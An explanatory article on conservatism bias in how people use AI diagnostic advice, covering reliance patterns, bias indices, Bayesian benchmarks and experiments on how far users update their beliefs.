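# Conservatism bias in the use of AI diagnostic advice, and the effect of confidence displays

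## What conservatism bias means when people take AI advice

Conservatism bias is the tendency to keep one's first answer, or change it too little, after receiving correct advice. Psychologists described it in the 1960s, in experiments on how people revise beliefs. Since 2023, researchers have also used the term for how people treat advice from artificial intelligence (AI), often in medical diagnosis. In a typical case, a medical student reads a breathless patient's chest X-ray and writes down pneumonia. A diagnostic program then gives the correct diagnosis, heart failure. The student looks at the X-ray again, finds the shadow that first suggested pneumonia, and leaves the answer unchanged.

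A hospital buys such a program for the cases in which the program is right and the reader is wrong, and in this case it got no benefit. The opposite error also happens, as when a student correctly diagnoses heart failure but drops the diagnosis because the program shows pneumonia. Much of the evidence on medical students points to this kind of over-reliance, so anyone who wants to correct how people use a diagnostic aid first has to find out whether they rely on it too little or too much.

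### Three things called conservative

The student in the example rejected correct advice. An observer who knows the true diagnosis can record this choice without asking the student about probabilities.

Conservatism can also be a matter of degree, when a person changes a belief less than Bayes' rule requires. Bayes' rule is the theorem that determines how far evidence should move a probability. Applied to advice, it gives a Bayesian benchmark, which is the belief a person should hold after the advice, given their earlier belief and the adviser's known accuracy. Suppose the student gives heart failure a 30% chance, and the program flags 80% of patients who have it and 20% of those who do not. Once the program flags this patient, the chance should rise to 63%. A student who goes only to 40% and one who goes to 55% have both moved too little, but a count of rejections would miss the second student,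 who now agrees with the program.

The two measures can also differ in the other direction. If the student had good reason to start at 10%, the benchmark would be 31%, and keeping the original diagnosis would be sound reasoning even though the program was right about this patient. A single rejection of correct advice is therefore weak evidence of bias, while a high rate of such rejections over many cases is much better evidence.

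Conservatism bias can apply to beliefs about the AI as well as beliefs about the patient's diagnosis. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) uses the term for slow learning about the AI. Participants watched a simulated assistant succeed and fail, and revised their estimates of its accuracy at roughly half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes. A doctor could be slow to revise beliefs about a program's accuracy and still weigh each piece of its advice correctly given those beliefs.

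Clinicians also use "conservative" to mean the more cautious treatment. Underweighting advice may or may not lead to cautious treatment, depending on the advice and on the treatment threshold, which is the probability of disease above which a clinician treats. Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics whenever bacterial infection seems more than 20% likely. If a reassuring result from the program should lower the doctor's estimate from 40% to 14%, but the doctor lowers it only to 25%, the doctor will still prescribe. After an alarming result, revising too little can keep the estimate below 20%, and the patient goes without antibiotics. The bias that researchers measure is rejecting correct advice or revising a belief too little, and the treatment is a possible consequence.

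### From bags of poker chips to diagnostic programs

The psychologist Ward Edwards gave the bias its name. In a well-known problem from his line of research, one bag of poker chips is 70% red and 30% blue, and another is the reverse. Someone picks a bag at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next, and gets eight red and four blue. When asked how likely it is that this is the mostly red bag, most people answer about 0.7. The correct answer is about 0.97, because each red chip multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so the four extra reds bring the odds to about 30 to 1.

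Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, ran three experiments of this general type and found that the shortfall did not depend on the starting probabilities but shrank as each observation became less informative. If that carries over to AI advice, users would fall furthest short of the benchmark with the most accurate programs, so better software alone may not fix the problem. Edwards, in *Conservatism in human information processing*, summed up the early research: people change their opinions in an orderly way, in proportion to Bayes' theorem, but the change is "insufficient in amount", and they need two to five observations to change their opinions as much as one observation should. He attributed most of this to people failing to combine the observations properly, even though they understood what each one meant.

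Not everyone accepted that conservatism was a fault. *The importance of being conservative* proves that someone who treats evidence as reliable when it may not be, or as independent when it is not, will usually end up too certain. Outside the laboratory, evidence is often unreliable, and often not independent. This matters for diagnosis because the student and the program look at the same X-ray, and a poor film may mislead both. A benchmark that treats their readings as independent would then overstate how much the student should change their mind, and some of the caution it counts as bias would be sensible.

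The other half of the idea comes from research on advice. In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to different levels on a judgment task and then offered them advice. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices, as if reluctant to refuse help outright. They took about twice as much on the most important judgments, apparently to share the responsibility. But participants shifted their estimates only 20 to 30% of the way towards the adviser's.

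Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found much the same with a simpler task. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, saw another student's estimate for each, and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. On average they moved 27% of the way toward the other student's estimate. At that rate, someone who dated the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and saw an estimate of 1830 would revise their answer to about 1885. Averaging the two estimates would have given 1867 or 1868, much closer to the correct date of 1869.

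Giving both opinions equal weight is a sensible standard there because the advisers were fellow students, on average as good as the people they advised. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that a person who gives equal weight to a more accurate adviser is already discounting the advice. Likewise, a doctor who gives equal weight to a diagnostic program that outperforms its users is relying on it too little.

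Yaniv's explanation, unlike Edwards's, is that people know the reasons behind their own answer but cannot see the reasons behind the adviser's, so their own seems better supported. His more knowledgeable participants, who had more reasons of their own, discounted advice more heavily. This explanation fits the student with the X-ray rather well, since the student had only two opinions to combine and had one visible shadow to support their own. Doing the arithmetic for the student would help if they combine evidence badly, as Edwards's account implies, but if Yaniv is right they may need to see the adviser's reasons.

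Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) applied the term "conservatism bias" to AI advice in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, a paper on how to measure technology's influence on human decisions. The term had referred to degrees of belief, but they used it for choices, so the bias could be measured by counting right and wrong answers. The terminology is still not settled. In *Calibrating Reliance*, Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini (2026) prefer "self-anchoring bias" and list other names for the same or a closely similar thing, including fixation, belief perseverance, cognitive inertia and egocentric advice discounting. A search under only one name will miss much of the evidence.

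### How it differs from algorithm aversion

Algorithm aversion is a dislike of algorithms as such. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) coined the term in *Algorithm Aversion* to describe people's preference for a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical model. In one of their five studies, participants acted as business-school admissions officers, predicted how well applicants would do, and then chose whether their pay would depend on their own predictions or the model's. Participants who had seen the model make predictions, including mistakes, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

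Conservatism bias and algorithm aversion can both lead the student to keep the diagnosis of pneumonia, but conservatism bias concerns one's own answer, while algorithm aversion concerns the source of the advice. The students Yaniv studied discounted advice from other students, even though no algorithm was involved. In another of the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, people chose between the model and another participant, and they showed algorithm aversion even though they had no forecast of their own to protect. A practical test is to present the same advice, with the same track record, under a colleague's name. If the student still keeps the diagnosis, algorithm aversion is not the reason.

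Conservatism and algorithm aversion also differ in how people respond to evidence. Conservatism in Edwards's sense is under-reaction, whereas Biswas and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as over-reaction, in which people lose more trust after a few visible errors than Bayes' rule would warrant. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice taking in decision making*, found that human advisers, too, lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

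### The terms for describing what users do

Most of the experiments use the human-first order, in which the user records an answer, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. For example, a student types "pneumonia", sees that the AI suggests "heart failure", and must then confirm or change the entry. Yaniv and Milyavsky, in *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, call the older version of this procedure, with human advisers, "decide-advice-revise". Researchers need the first answer to measure the advice's influence because, as Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Under what influence*, a final answer that matches the AI's may only mean that the user already thought so.

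Researchers can write each case as a reliance pattern, three digits showing whether the first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer were right (1) or wrong (0). The student who kept the pneumonia diagnosis produced 010, because only the AI's advice was right. Campagner and colleagues use "reliance" only for this behaviour and "trust" for the attitude behind it. A doctor may trust a program in general and still overrule it on a given patient.

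Automation bias is giving up a correct answer to follow wrong AI advice. For example, a student correctly diagnoses a broken rib, sees "no fracture" on the screen and deletes the diagnosis (100). Appropriate reliance is following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. The same student would show it by changing a diagnosis of pneumonia to heart failure for the first patient (011) and keeping the broken rib diagnosis for the next (101).

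The human-first order may increase the bias it helps to measure, because people commit to an answer before they see any advice. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) compared people who could form their own estimate before using others' opinions with people who could not. Those who could not made better estimates but were less confident in them. This favors showing the advice first, but users then have no opinion of their own to help them catch the program's mistakes. Cabitza and Campagner (2025) compared ways of combining human and AI judgment on several diagnostic tasks and found that no single protocol was best for all of them.

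### Why a remedy for one bias can worsen the other

Suppose the student and the program disagree on 100 patients, and the program is right in 60 cases and the student in the other 40. If the student cannot tell these cases apart and follows the program half the time, the student rejects correct advice 30 times and accepts wrong advice 20 times. A training course then praises the program, and the student starts to follow it in 80% of disagreements. Rejections of correct advice fall from 30 to 12, but acceptances of wrong advice rise from 20 to 32. The number of correct final answers rises from 50 to 56, although the student gives up 12 more of their own correct diagnoses than before. Whether the course benefits patients overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A course that warned about the program's mistakes would have the opposite effect on each of these numbers.

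This is why Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini recommend training users who cling to their own answers to trust the program more, and training users who defer too readily to examine its output. Either kind of training changes how willing users are to follow advice in general. To reduce both errors at once, users need help telling when the program is right and when it is wrong.

A confidence display is meant to help people tell good advice from bad. It is any sign of how sure the AI is of one recommendation, such as a number, a word, a colour or a list of alternatives with probabilities. "Heart failure, 90%" is an example. The display can help only as far as it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the advice is right. If a program marks 50 diagnoses as 80% certain, about 40 of them should be correct.

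A program that is right on 60% of patients and shows "60%" for every one of them is perfectly calibrated, but the student learns nothing about which advice to reject. Poor calibration does harm, because "high confidence" beside a wrong diagnosis encourages automation bias, while "low confidence" beside a right one gives the student a reason to keep the diagnosis of pneumonia. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found both effects among people solving logic puzzles.

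## Counting how often users reject correct advice

Researchers can count how often users of a diagnostic aid cling to their own answers. To do this, they need cases with a known diagnosis, the answer each user would have given alone, and a program that is sometimes wrong.

### Sorting cases into eight patterns

In the human-first order, each case has the user's first answer, the AI's advice and the user's final answer. Researchers mark each of the three as right (1) or wrong (0), so each case fits one of eight reliance patterns.

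Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, followed these steps with 223 dermatologists. Each dermatologist rated 24 images of skin lesions on a slider from benign to malignant, saw the AI's rating, and could then change their own. The researchers made the AI wrong on five of the images. A test needs such errors because users can show automation bias only when the advice is wrong. A program that is right 95% of the time makes only about ten mistakes in 200 cases, and the user will have misdiagnosed some of those patients too.

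The table sorts 200 invented cases in which users decided whether an X-ray showed a fracture. The program was right in 150 of them. The users were right in 130 on their own and in 140 after seeing its advice. The names come from *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments.

| Pattern | What happened | Names in the literature | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
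| 000 | User and AI both wrong, user stayed wrong | Detrimental reliance | 19 |
| 001 | User and AI both wrong, user changed to the right answer | Beneficial under-reliance | 1 |
| 010 | User wrong, rejected correct advice | Incorrect self-reliance, detrimental self-reliance | 30 |
| 011 | User wrong, accepted correct advice | Correct AI reliance, beneficial over-reliance | 20 |
| 100 | User right, accepted wrong advice | Incorrect AI reliance, detrimental over-reliance | 9 |
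| 101 | User right, rejected wrong advice | Correct self-reliance, beneficial self-reliance | 21 |
| 110 | User and AI both right, user changed to a wrong answer | Detrimental under-reliance | 2 |
| 111 | User and AI both right, user stayed right | Beneficial reliance | 98 |

The digits are less likely to mislead than the names. "Beneficial over-reliance", for example, is an odd label for a user who corrected a mistake by taking good advice.

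### Why the first answer matters

The program gave correct advice in 150 cases, but in 100 of them the user already had the right diagnosis before seeing it. The advice could correct a mistake in only the other 50 cases, and users rejected it in 30 of those, or 60%. If the researchers had recorded only the advice and the final answers, they would have seen that users ended up wrong in 32 of the 150 cases and might have reported that users reject correct advice 21% of the time.

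A control group that works without the AI shows how accurate unaided users are on average, but not which cases the aided users would have got wrong without it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise treats reliance as unknowable when the person and the AI already agree. Applying these definitions requires knowing each person's answer before they see the advice, and participants gave one in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

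Participants can give their first answers well before they see the advice. In a design that Guo and colleagues describe, participants work through all 20 cases alone and then go through the same cases again with the AI. The delay may weaken the commitment that people feel to an answer they have just typed. But some will change their minds on a second look for reasons unrelated to the advice, and those changes, for better or worse, will be wrongly attributed to the AI.

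### Two rates and two odds ratios

The simplest summary uses only the cases in which one party was right and the other wrong. Writing N010 for the number of cases with pattern 010, and so on:

Relative AI reliance = N011 / (N010 + N011)

Relative self-reliance = N101 / (N100 + N101)

Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that users corrected by taking correct advice. In the table it is 20 out of 50, or 40%, so users rejected correct advice in the other 60%. Relative self-reliance is the share of correct first answers that users kept after receiving wrong advice, here 21 out of 30, or 70%. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, credit both rates to Schemmer and colleagues. A user who always follows correct advice and always rejects wrong advice scores 100% on both.

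Campagner and colleagues prefer odds ratios. The odds of an event are the number of times it happened divided by the number of times it did not. Their index of conservatism bias divides the odds of rejecting correct advice by the odds of accepting it, with N standing for all the cases in the study:

Conservatism bias = [N010 / (N − N010)] / [N011 / (N − N011)]

With the figures in the table, this is (30/170) / (20/180), or about 1.59. The index of automation bias has the same form and uses the cases of wrong advice:

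Automation bias = [N100 / (N − N100)] / [N101 / (N − N101)]

Here the ratio is (9/191) / (21/179), or about 0.40. A ratio of 1 means that users followed wrong advice as often as they resisted it, and a lower ratio means that they resisted it more often. By this standard the users in the table lean towards conservatism bias and show no sign of automation bias. Yet they gave up 9 of the 30 correct diagnoses that the program contradicted (30%), which a hospital may well find too many.

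Under Campagner and colleagues' formula, the automation bias index equals 1 when relative self-reliance is 50% and has no finite value when relative self-reliance is 0. In the original paper, they mistakenly write that the index equals 1 when relative self-reliance is 0.

Some researchers report the natural logarithm of each ratio, which for the table gives 0.46 for conservatism bias and −0.91 for automation bias. On this scale zero is neutral, and equally strong tendencies in opposite directions differ only in sign. For example, ratios of 2 and 0.5 become 0.69 and −0.69. Cabitza and colleagues publish logarithms, whereas Fregosi and colleagues publish plain ratios. Confusing the two can reverse a conclusion, because a conservatism score of 0.5 means that users mostly accepted correct advice if it is a plain ratio, but mostly rejected it if it is a logarithm.

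The logarithm also makes it easier to estimate the margin of error. Cabitza and colleagues approximate its variance by adding the reciprocals of the four numbers in the formula. For conservatism bias in the table, the variance is 1/30 + 1/170 + 1/20 + 1/180, or about 0.095, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.87 to 2.90 for the ratio. The interval includes 1, so 30 rejections against 20 acceptances don't establish that these users reject correct advice more often than they accept it.

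Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. If ten users judged 20 X-rays each, two users who often reject advice could account for half of the rejections. Campagner and colleagues use the bootstrap, a method that recalculates an index on many random resamples of the data. If the question is about users in general, each resample should consist of randomly drawn users with all their answers, rather than single cases.

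### The formula for appropriate reliance

The two rates leave out every case in which the user and the program agreed at the start, and the two ratios count such cases only as part of N. Cabitza and colleagues give credit for some of them in a single score:

Appropriate reliance = (N011 + N101 + N001 + N000↓ + N111↑) / N

The researchers record the user's confidence with both the first and the final answer, and the arrows show whether it rose or fell. N111↑ counts the cases in which user and program were both right and the user became more confident. N000↓ counts those in which both were wrong and the user became less confident, which shows some doubt. If confidence rose in 33 of the 98 cases with pattern 111 and fell in 5 of the 19 with pattern 000, the score for the table is (20 + 21 + 1 + 5 + 33) / 200, or 40%.

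The score depends too heavily on the arrows. The same diagnoses would score 21% if nobody's confidence had changed, and almost 80% if it had moved the right way in every case. On the grading scale that Cabitza and colleagues propose, the first score is "poor" and the second is "excellent". The score also penalises users who were already certain and correct, because their confidence cannot rise any further. It is therefore a poor basis for comparing groups that start with different levels of confidence, such as consultants and students.

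### Where the counts can mislead

Far fewer cases can reveal either bias than the size of a study suggests. In the table, 50 of the 200 cases can reveal conservatism bias and 30 can reveal automation bias. The dermatologists studied by Küper and colleagues made 5,352 judgments, of which 1,384 paired a wrong first answer with correct advice and only 569 paired a right first answer with wrong advice. Each dermatologist therefore made about six judgments of the first kind and two or three of the second. Such a study can describe the group, but a single changed answer would move one doctor's relative AI reliance by about 16 percentage points, so the results should not be used to decide who needs retraining.

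If a quarter of cases qualify, a team needs roughly 800 cases to estimate the rejection rate to within about 7 percentage points, and more if each user contributes many cases. Choosing harder cases raises the share that qualify, but the result then applies only to hard cases.

How a study defines a right answer can also add to the number of rejections it counts. Küper and colleagues counted a malignant lesion as correctly judged only if the slider stood at 61 or above, out of 100. A doctor who first set it at 20, saw the AI at 80 and moved to 55 would have gone more than halfway towards the advice, but the pattern would still be 010.

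When a question has more than two possible answers, a user can abandon their first answer and still be counted as conservative. The logic puzzles in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues had five options each. A participant who chose B, saw the correct advice C and switched to D would be counted the same way as one who stayed with B. If users rejected correct advice in 30 of 50 cases (60%) but switched to another wrong answer in 6 of those, they would have kept their own wrong answer in only 24 cases (48%).

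The pattern 000 can include cases of the reverse problem, in which a user switches from one wrong answer to a different wrong answer given by the AI. Researchers can identify these cases only if they record each answer as well as whether it was correct.

A user who often rejects correct advice may still be acting sensibly. Suppose a radiologist is right about fractures in 90% of X-rays and the program in 60%, and that their mistakes are independent. When the two disagree, the radiologist is right about 86% of the time, so without further information the best policy is to overrule the program every time. A radiologist who does so has a relative AI reliance of zero, the worst possible score.

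Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call the usual method "outcome-graded" because it judges a decision by how the case turned out. They give the example of two loan applications with identical details and identical AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. Under this method, following the advice is appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, even though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the user's strategy, which is sound if the user follows the AI whenever it is more likely than the user to be right.

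The table allows a rough check of whether users relied on the program too little. User and program initially disagreed in 80 cases, and the program was right in 50 of them. The users' final answers were right in 41, a figure that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports as accuracy with initial disagreement. They would have got 50 right if they had always accepted the program's advice, so they did rely on it too little, which the rejection rate alone could not establish.

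Guo and colleagues also separate the errors caused by following the AI too rarely or too often from those caused by following it in the wrong cases. The users in the table followed the program in 29 of the 80 disagreements. If they had chosen those 29 perfectly, they would have got 59 of the 80 right, so 18 of their 39 errors came from choosing the wrong cases and 21 from following too rarely. This calculation overstates how well users could have done, since it assumes that someone could have recognised every piece of good advice.

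The distinction still matters when choosing a remedy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on law-school admission questions and found that people had followed the AI slightly too often, but most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would have helped very little.

Finally, the conservatism ratio is an odds ratio, so unlike the rejection rate, it changes with the number of cases that have nothing to do with rejection. With 30 rejections and 20 acceptances, the rejection rate is 60% whatever the size of the study, but the conservatism ratio is 2.25 in a study of 50 cases, 1.59 in a study of 200, and 1.51 in a study of 2,000. Two hospitals whose users reject correct advice at the same rate can therefore get different ratios because one of them tested more easy X-rays.

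Campagner and colleagues defend using N because it draws on the whole sample and so tends to reduce uncertainty, but the gain is small. Increasing the sample from 200 cases to 2,000 without adding any rejections or acceptances narrows the 95% interval only from 0.87–2.90 to 0.85–2.66. For most readers, the better figure is the rejection rate, reported with the number of qualifying cases.

Researchers have not settled on one measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 10 reported relative AI reliance, and 8 reported a separate rate of under-reliance. A study should report the raw counts for all eight patterns alongside whichever index it uses, as Küper and colleagues do, because readers can calculate either rate or either odds ratio from the counts but cannot recover the counts from a ratio. It should also report the number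 of users, the number of answer options, the rule for marking an answer correct, and whether the ratios are logarithms.

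## Measuring how far users change their beliefs

A final answer shows only which diagnosis the user thinks is most likely. Suppose a program chooses among five diagnoses, is correct for 73% of patients, and correctly suggests heart failure for this one. One student gives heart failure a 5% chance and pneumonia 90% before seeing the advice, and 45% and 50% afterwards. The student still answers pneumonia, so the case counts as a rejection of correct advice (010). A second student moves from 48% for heart failure and 52% for pneumonia to 51% and 49%. This student's answer changes to heart failure, so the case counts as an acceptance (011).

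Yet the first student's estimate changed a lot and the second's barely changed. By Bayes' rule, the first should have moved only to 36% and the second to 91%, so the student who "rejected" the advice gave it too much weight and the one who "accepted" it gave it far too little. Researchers can detect this only by asking for probabilities before and after the advice.

### Making honest reports pay

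People may not report probabilities carefully unless they have a financial reason to, but paying them in proportion to the probability they put on the correct diagnosis encourages them to exaggerate. A student who thought heart failure was 55% likely would earn the most on average by reporting 100%.

A quadratic scoring rule removes that temptation. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, asked medical students to spread 100 percentage points over five possible medications, once before and once after seeing an AI's advice. Each report earned:

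Payment in yuan = 2 − Σ(pⱼ − xⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the probability reported for option j, and xⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. If the student's true beliefs are qⱼ, the expected payment works out as:

2 − Σqⱼ(1 − qⱼ) − Σ(pⱼ − qⱼ)²

The student's report affects only the last sum, which is zero when every reported probability matches the true belief and positive otherwise. A student who thinks heart failure is 55% likely and pneumonia 45% likely can expect to earn about 1.51 yuan by reporting those probabilities and 1.10 yuan by claiming to be certain of heart failure.

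However, small exaggerations cost little. The same student would lose only 0.045 yuan, less than one US cent, by reporting 70% and 30%. The rule also assumes that people care only about their average earnings. Someone who dislikes risk can make the payment more predictable by reporting probabilities closer together than they actually believe, and a researcher could mistake this for conservatism.

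The binarized scoring rule deals with risk by turning the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, offered some of their 227 radiologists a $120 prize on these terms. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, offered $6 to people guessing ages from photographs. (A DGP, or data-generating process, is whatever produces the information, here an AI.) Kovach and colleagues left out the formula and told participants only that honest reports gave them the best chance of winning, because earlier research had found that explaining the rule in detail can make reports less truthful.

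### The benchmark for five options

Suppose a student gives a patient a 30% chance of having heart failure before the program recommends that diagnosis. Among 1,000 such patients, 300 have heart failure, and the program recommends the correct diagnosis for 73% of them, or 219. The other 700 have one of the four remaining diagnoses. The program is wrong about 27% of these patients, and if its errors are spread evenly across the four wrong options, it recommends heart failure for a quarter of that 27%, or about 47 patients. It therefore recommends heart failure for about 266 patients, 219 of whom have it, so the student's belief should rise to 82%.

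In general, with p for the user's starting belief in the recommended option, μ for the AI's accuracy and n for the number of options, the Bayesian benchmark is:

Belief after advice = pμ / [pμ + (1 − p)(1 − μ)/(n − 1)]

The benchmark depends heavily on the number of options. With only two, the same starting belief and accuracy give 54%, because every time the AI is wrong about a patient without heart failure, it recommends heart failure. Researchers therefore cannot apply a benchmark from a yes-or-no task to a list of diagnoses.

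### Two ways to express the shortfall

Suppose the student stops at 55% instead of going on to 82%. One way to describe the shortfall is to ask how accurate the program would have to be for 55% to be the correct belief. Solving the benchmark for μ gives the implied accuracy formula that Khanna and colleagues use, with π for the user's belief after the advice:

Implied accuracy = [π(1 − p)/(n − 1)] / [p(1 − π) + π(1 − p)/(n − 1)]

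For this student, the numerator is 0.55 × 0.70 / 4, or 0.096, and the denominator is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.096, or 0.231. The implied accuracy is about 42%, so the student acted as if the program were much less accurate than its actual 73%.

Khanna and colleagues illustrate the formula with a physician who moves from 30% to 85%. They say this implies an accuracy of about 85%, 12 points above the true 73%, but their formula gives 77%. The numerator is 0.85 × 0.70 / 4, or 0.149, and the denominator is 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.149, or 0.194. The physician therefore relied on the AI slightly too much, by 4 points instead of 12. A final belief of 85% implies an accuracy of 85% only if the physician started at 20%, where all five options are equally likely. A physician starting at 30% would have to reach 91% to imply the same accuracy.

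Implied accuracy is easy to explain to a hospital committee, but its lowest and highest values can be misread. With five options, a user who ignores the advice completely has an implied accuracy of 20%, the same as random guessing. A user who finishes at 100% confidence has an implied accuracy of 100% from almost any starting point. Someone who goes from 90% to 99% has an implied accuracy of 73%, which is correct for this program, but someone who rounds that 99% up to 100% appears to think the program is infallible. A few such reports can raise the average, so the median is safer.

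The other measure of the shortfall is the weight the student gave the advice, calculated in log odds. The student's odds on heart failure went from 0.30/0.70, or 0.43, to 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, so the advice multiplied them by 2.85. The program has a 0.73 chance of naming heart failure when that is the diagnosis and a 0.0675 chance when it is not, so the advice should have multiplied the odds by 0.73/0.0675, or 10.8. The natural logarithms of 2.85 and 10.8 are 1.05 and 2.38, so the student gave the advice a weight of 1.05/2.38, or about 0.44. The weight is 1 for a Bayesian and 0 for someone who ignores the advice.

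That calculation assumes that the student gave full weight to their own starting belief, and people may discount that too. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use an equation with two weights, which they take from the economist David Grether:

Log odds after advice = b × (log of the ratio the advice should multiply the odds by) + d × (log odds before advice)

A Bayesian gives full weight to both the AI's advice (b = 1) and their own information (d = 1). "Automation neglect" means that b is smaller than d, so the person underweights the AI relative to their own information. Researchers need many cases with different starting beliefs to estimate both weights, because different pairs of weights can explain the same change in a single case. For example, if the student's d were 0.78 instead of 1, the same move from 30% to 55% would give b = 0.36.

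### How fast people learn how good an AI is

If the implied accuracy is 42%, the student may think the program is right only 42% of the time, or may know the true figure and still give the advice too little weight. Better information about the program would help with the first problem but perhaps not the second.

Biswas and colleagues studied how people form beliefs about an AI's accuracy. Their 240 participants worked with one simulated assistant on three tasks: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. The assistant was right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks, respectively. In each of ten rounds per task, participants either answered or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

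The Bayesian benchmark for such estimates depends on how firmly a person holds the starting belief, so participants also predicted how they would react to the AI's first answer. Suppose someone starts at 60% and expects to go to 64% if the AI is right and 54% if it is wrong. The 10-point gap between these predictions means that the first answer counts for a tenth of the total evidence, as if the person had already seen nine answers. After a right answer, the benchmark is a rise of 4 points, and later answers should have smaller and smaller effects.

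On average, participants revised their beliefs 0.52 times as much as the benchmark, so this person would have gone up by about 2 points. This estimate uses the 3,430 revisions that passed the strictest checks on whether people's predictions made sense. Looser checks, with up to 6,560 revisions, gave estimates between 0.47 and 0.49. Some of the shortfall may be an artefact, because the benchmark relies on people's guesses about their own future reactions. Those guesses are noisy, and noise in a benchmark tends to push this kind of estimate towards zero. Still, people seem to learn slowly how good an AI is, even with immediate feedback, which doctors rarely get.

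Participants also carried some of their confidence in the AI from one task to the next. A participant who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI began the next about 3 points more confident, although the AI's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in the other. A radiologist might similarly judge a program's reading of fractures partly by its record on pneumonia.

### Thresholds beyond which people did not update

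Kovach and colleagues measured how people respond to a single piece of advice. They showed 160 photographs of faces to 377 US residents, who used a slider to give the probability that each person was over 21. An AI assistant then gave its advice, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and participants could move the slider again. Either the first or the second estimate could determine the bonus, so participants had reason to take both seriously. The AI classified 76% of the faces correctly. Participants classified 62% correctly before the advice and 66% after it, counting any probability above 50% as an answer of "over 21".

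In 78.6% of the 60,252 pairs of reports, the second was identical to the first. Fitting the equation with two weights to all the pairs gave 0.51 for the AI's advice and 0.78 for people's own starting beliefs. But reactions varied widely, which these averages don't show. The table compares the average reports with the Bayesian benchmark, calculated from how often the AI gave each recommendation for people over and under 21.

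| First belief that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Bayesian benchmark | Average second belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | Over 21 | 7% | 32% |
| 40–50% (taken as 45%) | Over 21 | 69% | 53% |
| 50–60% (taken as 55%) | Under 21 | 23% | 47% |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | Under 21 | 91% | 78% |

When the AI contradicted them, participants who were unsure moved at most about a third as far as they should have, while those who were almost certain moved too far. The benchmark assumes that the first report accurately states what the participant believed. But a first report of 2% may not have been a firm belief, and people who know that they tend to be overconfident are right to back away from their first estimate when something contradicts them.

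Participants mostly ignored advice that agreed with what they already thought. After "More likely Over 21", the average change was indistinguishable from zero for participants who had started above 62%, and the same was true after "More likely Under 21" for those who had started below 31%. Under Bayes' rule, someone at 70% should move to about 87% after "More likely Over 21". A doctor who reacted this way would keep a correct diagnosis, so a count of final answers would show no error, but the doctor might order a further test that the program's agreement had made unnecessary.

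A simple rule captured 91% of the predictable variation in the average responses, compared with 42% for the two-weight equation. Under this rule, people keep their belief if it is already on the AI's side of 50%, and otherwise move a little over halfway to 50%. The phrase "more likely" may have encouraged this reaction, since someone at 70% already agrees that the person is more likely over 21. A display that gave a probability might not produce the same thresholds.

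Participants varied a good deal. Only 47% had clear thresholds for both recommendations, and 32 people never changed an answer. The participants were laypeople who took a median of four seconds to make their first judgment, so the exact thresholds are unlikely to hold for doctors reading X-rays.

Both experiments produced an estimate near one half, but the 0.52 from Biswas and colleagues measures how fast people learn about an AI, and the 0.51 from Kovach and colleagues measures how much weight people give its advice. Neither figure means that a typical user moves halfway on a typical case, and the photograph experiment shows how wrong that reading would be.

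The results from medical students differ again, since those whom Khanna and colleagues tested had an average implied accuracy above the AI's true accuracy.

### When a small change is the right one

The 82% benchmark assumes the student knows that the program is right 73% of the time. A doctor may have good reason to doubt such a figure, for instance because it comes from another hospital with different patients. Suppose the student thinks the program is equally likely to be 73% accurate or no better than guessing among the five options, which would make it 20% accurate. The average is 46.5%, which lowers the benchmark to 60%. A student who moves to 60% has reasoned correctly, even though the accuracy implied by their answer is well below the program's true accuracy.

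Kovach and colleagues tested whether doubt of this kind explained their results. They told about half of the participants that the AI was right approximately 76% of the time, and how often it was right about people over and under 21. This made little difference to how participants updated. It also made little difference to their final estimates of the AI's overall accuracy, which averaged 68% among those given the figure and 67% among the rest. Even someone who believed the AI was right 68% of the time should have raised their estimate from 45% to about 63% when the AI's answer was "Over 21", but participants stopped at about 53%. Doubts about accuracy therefore explain only part of the shortfall in that experiment.

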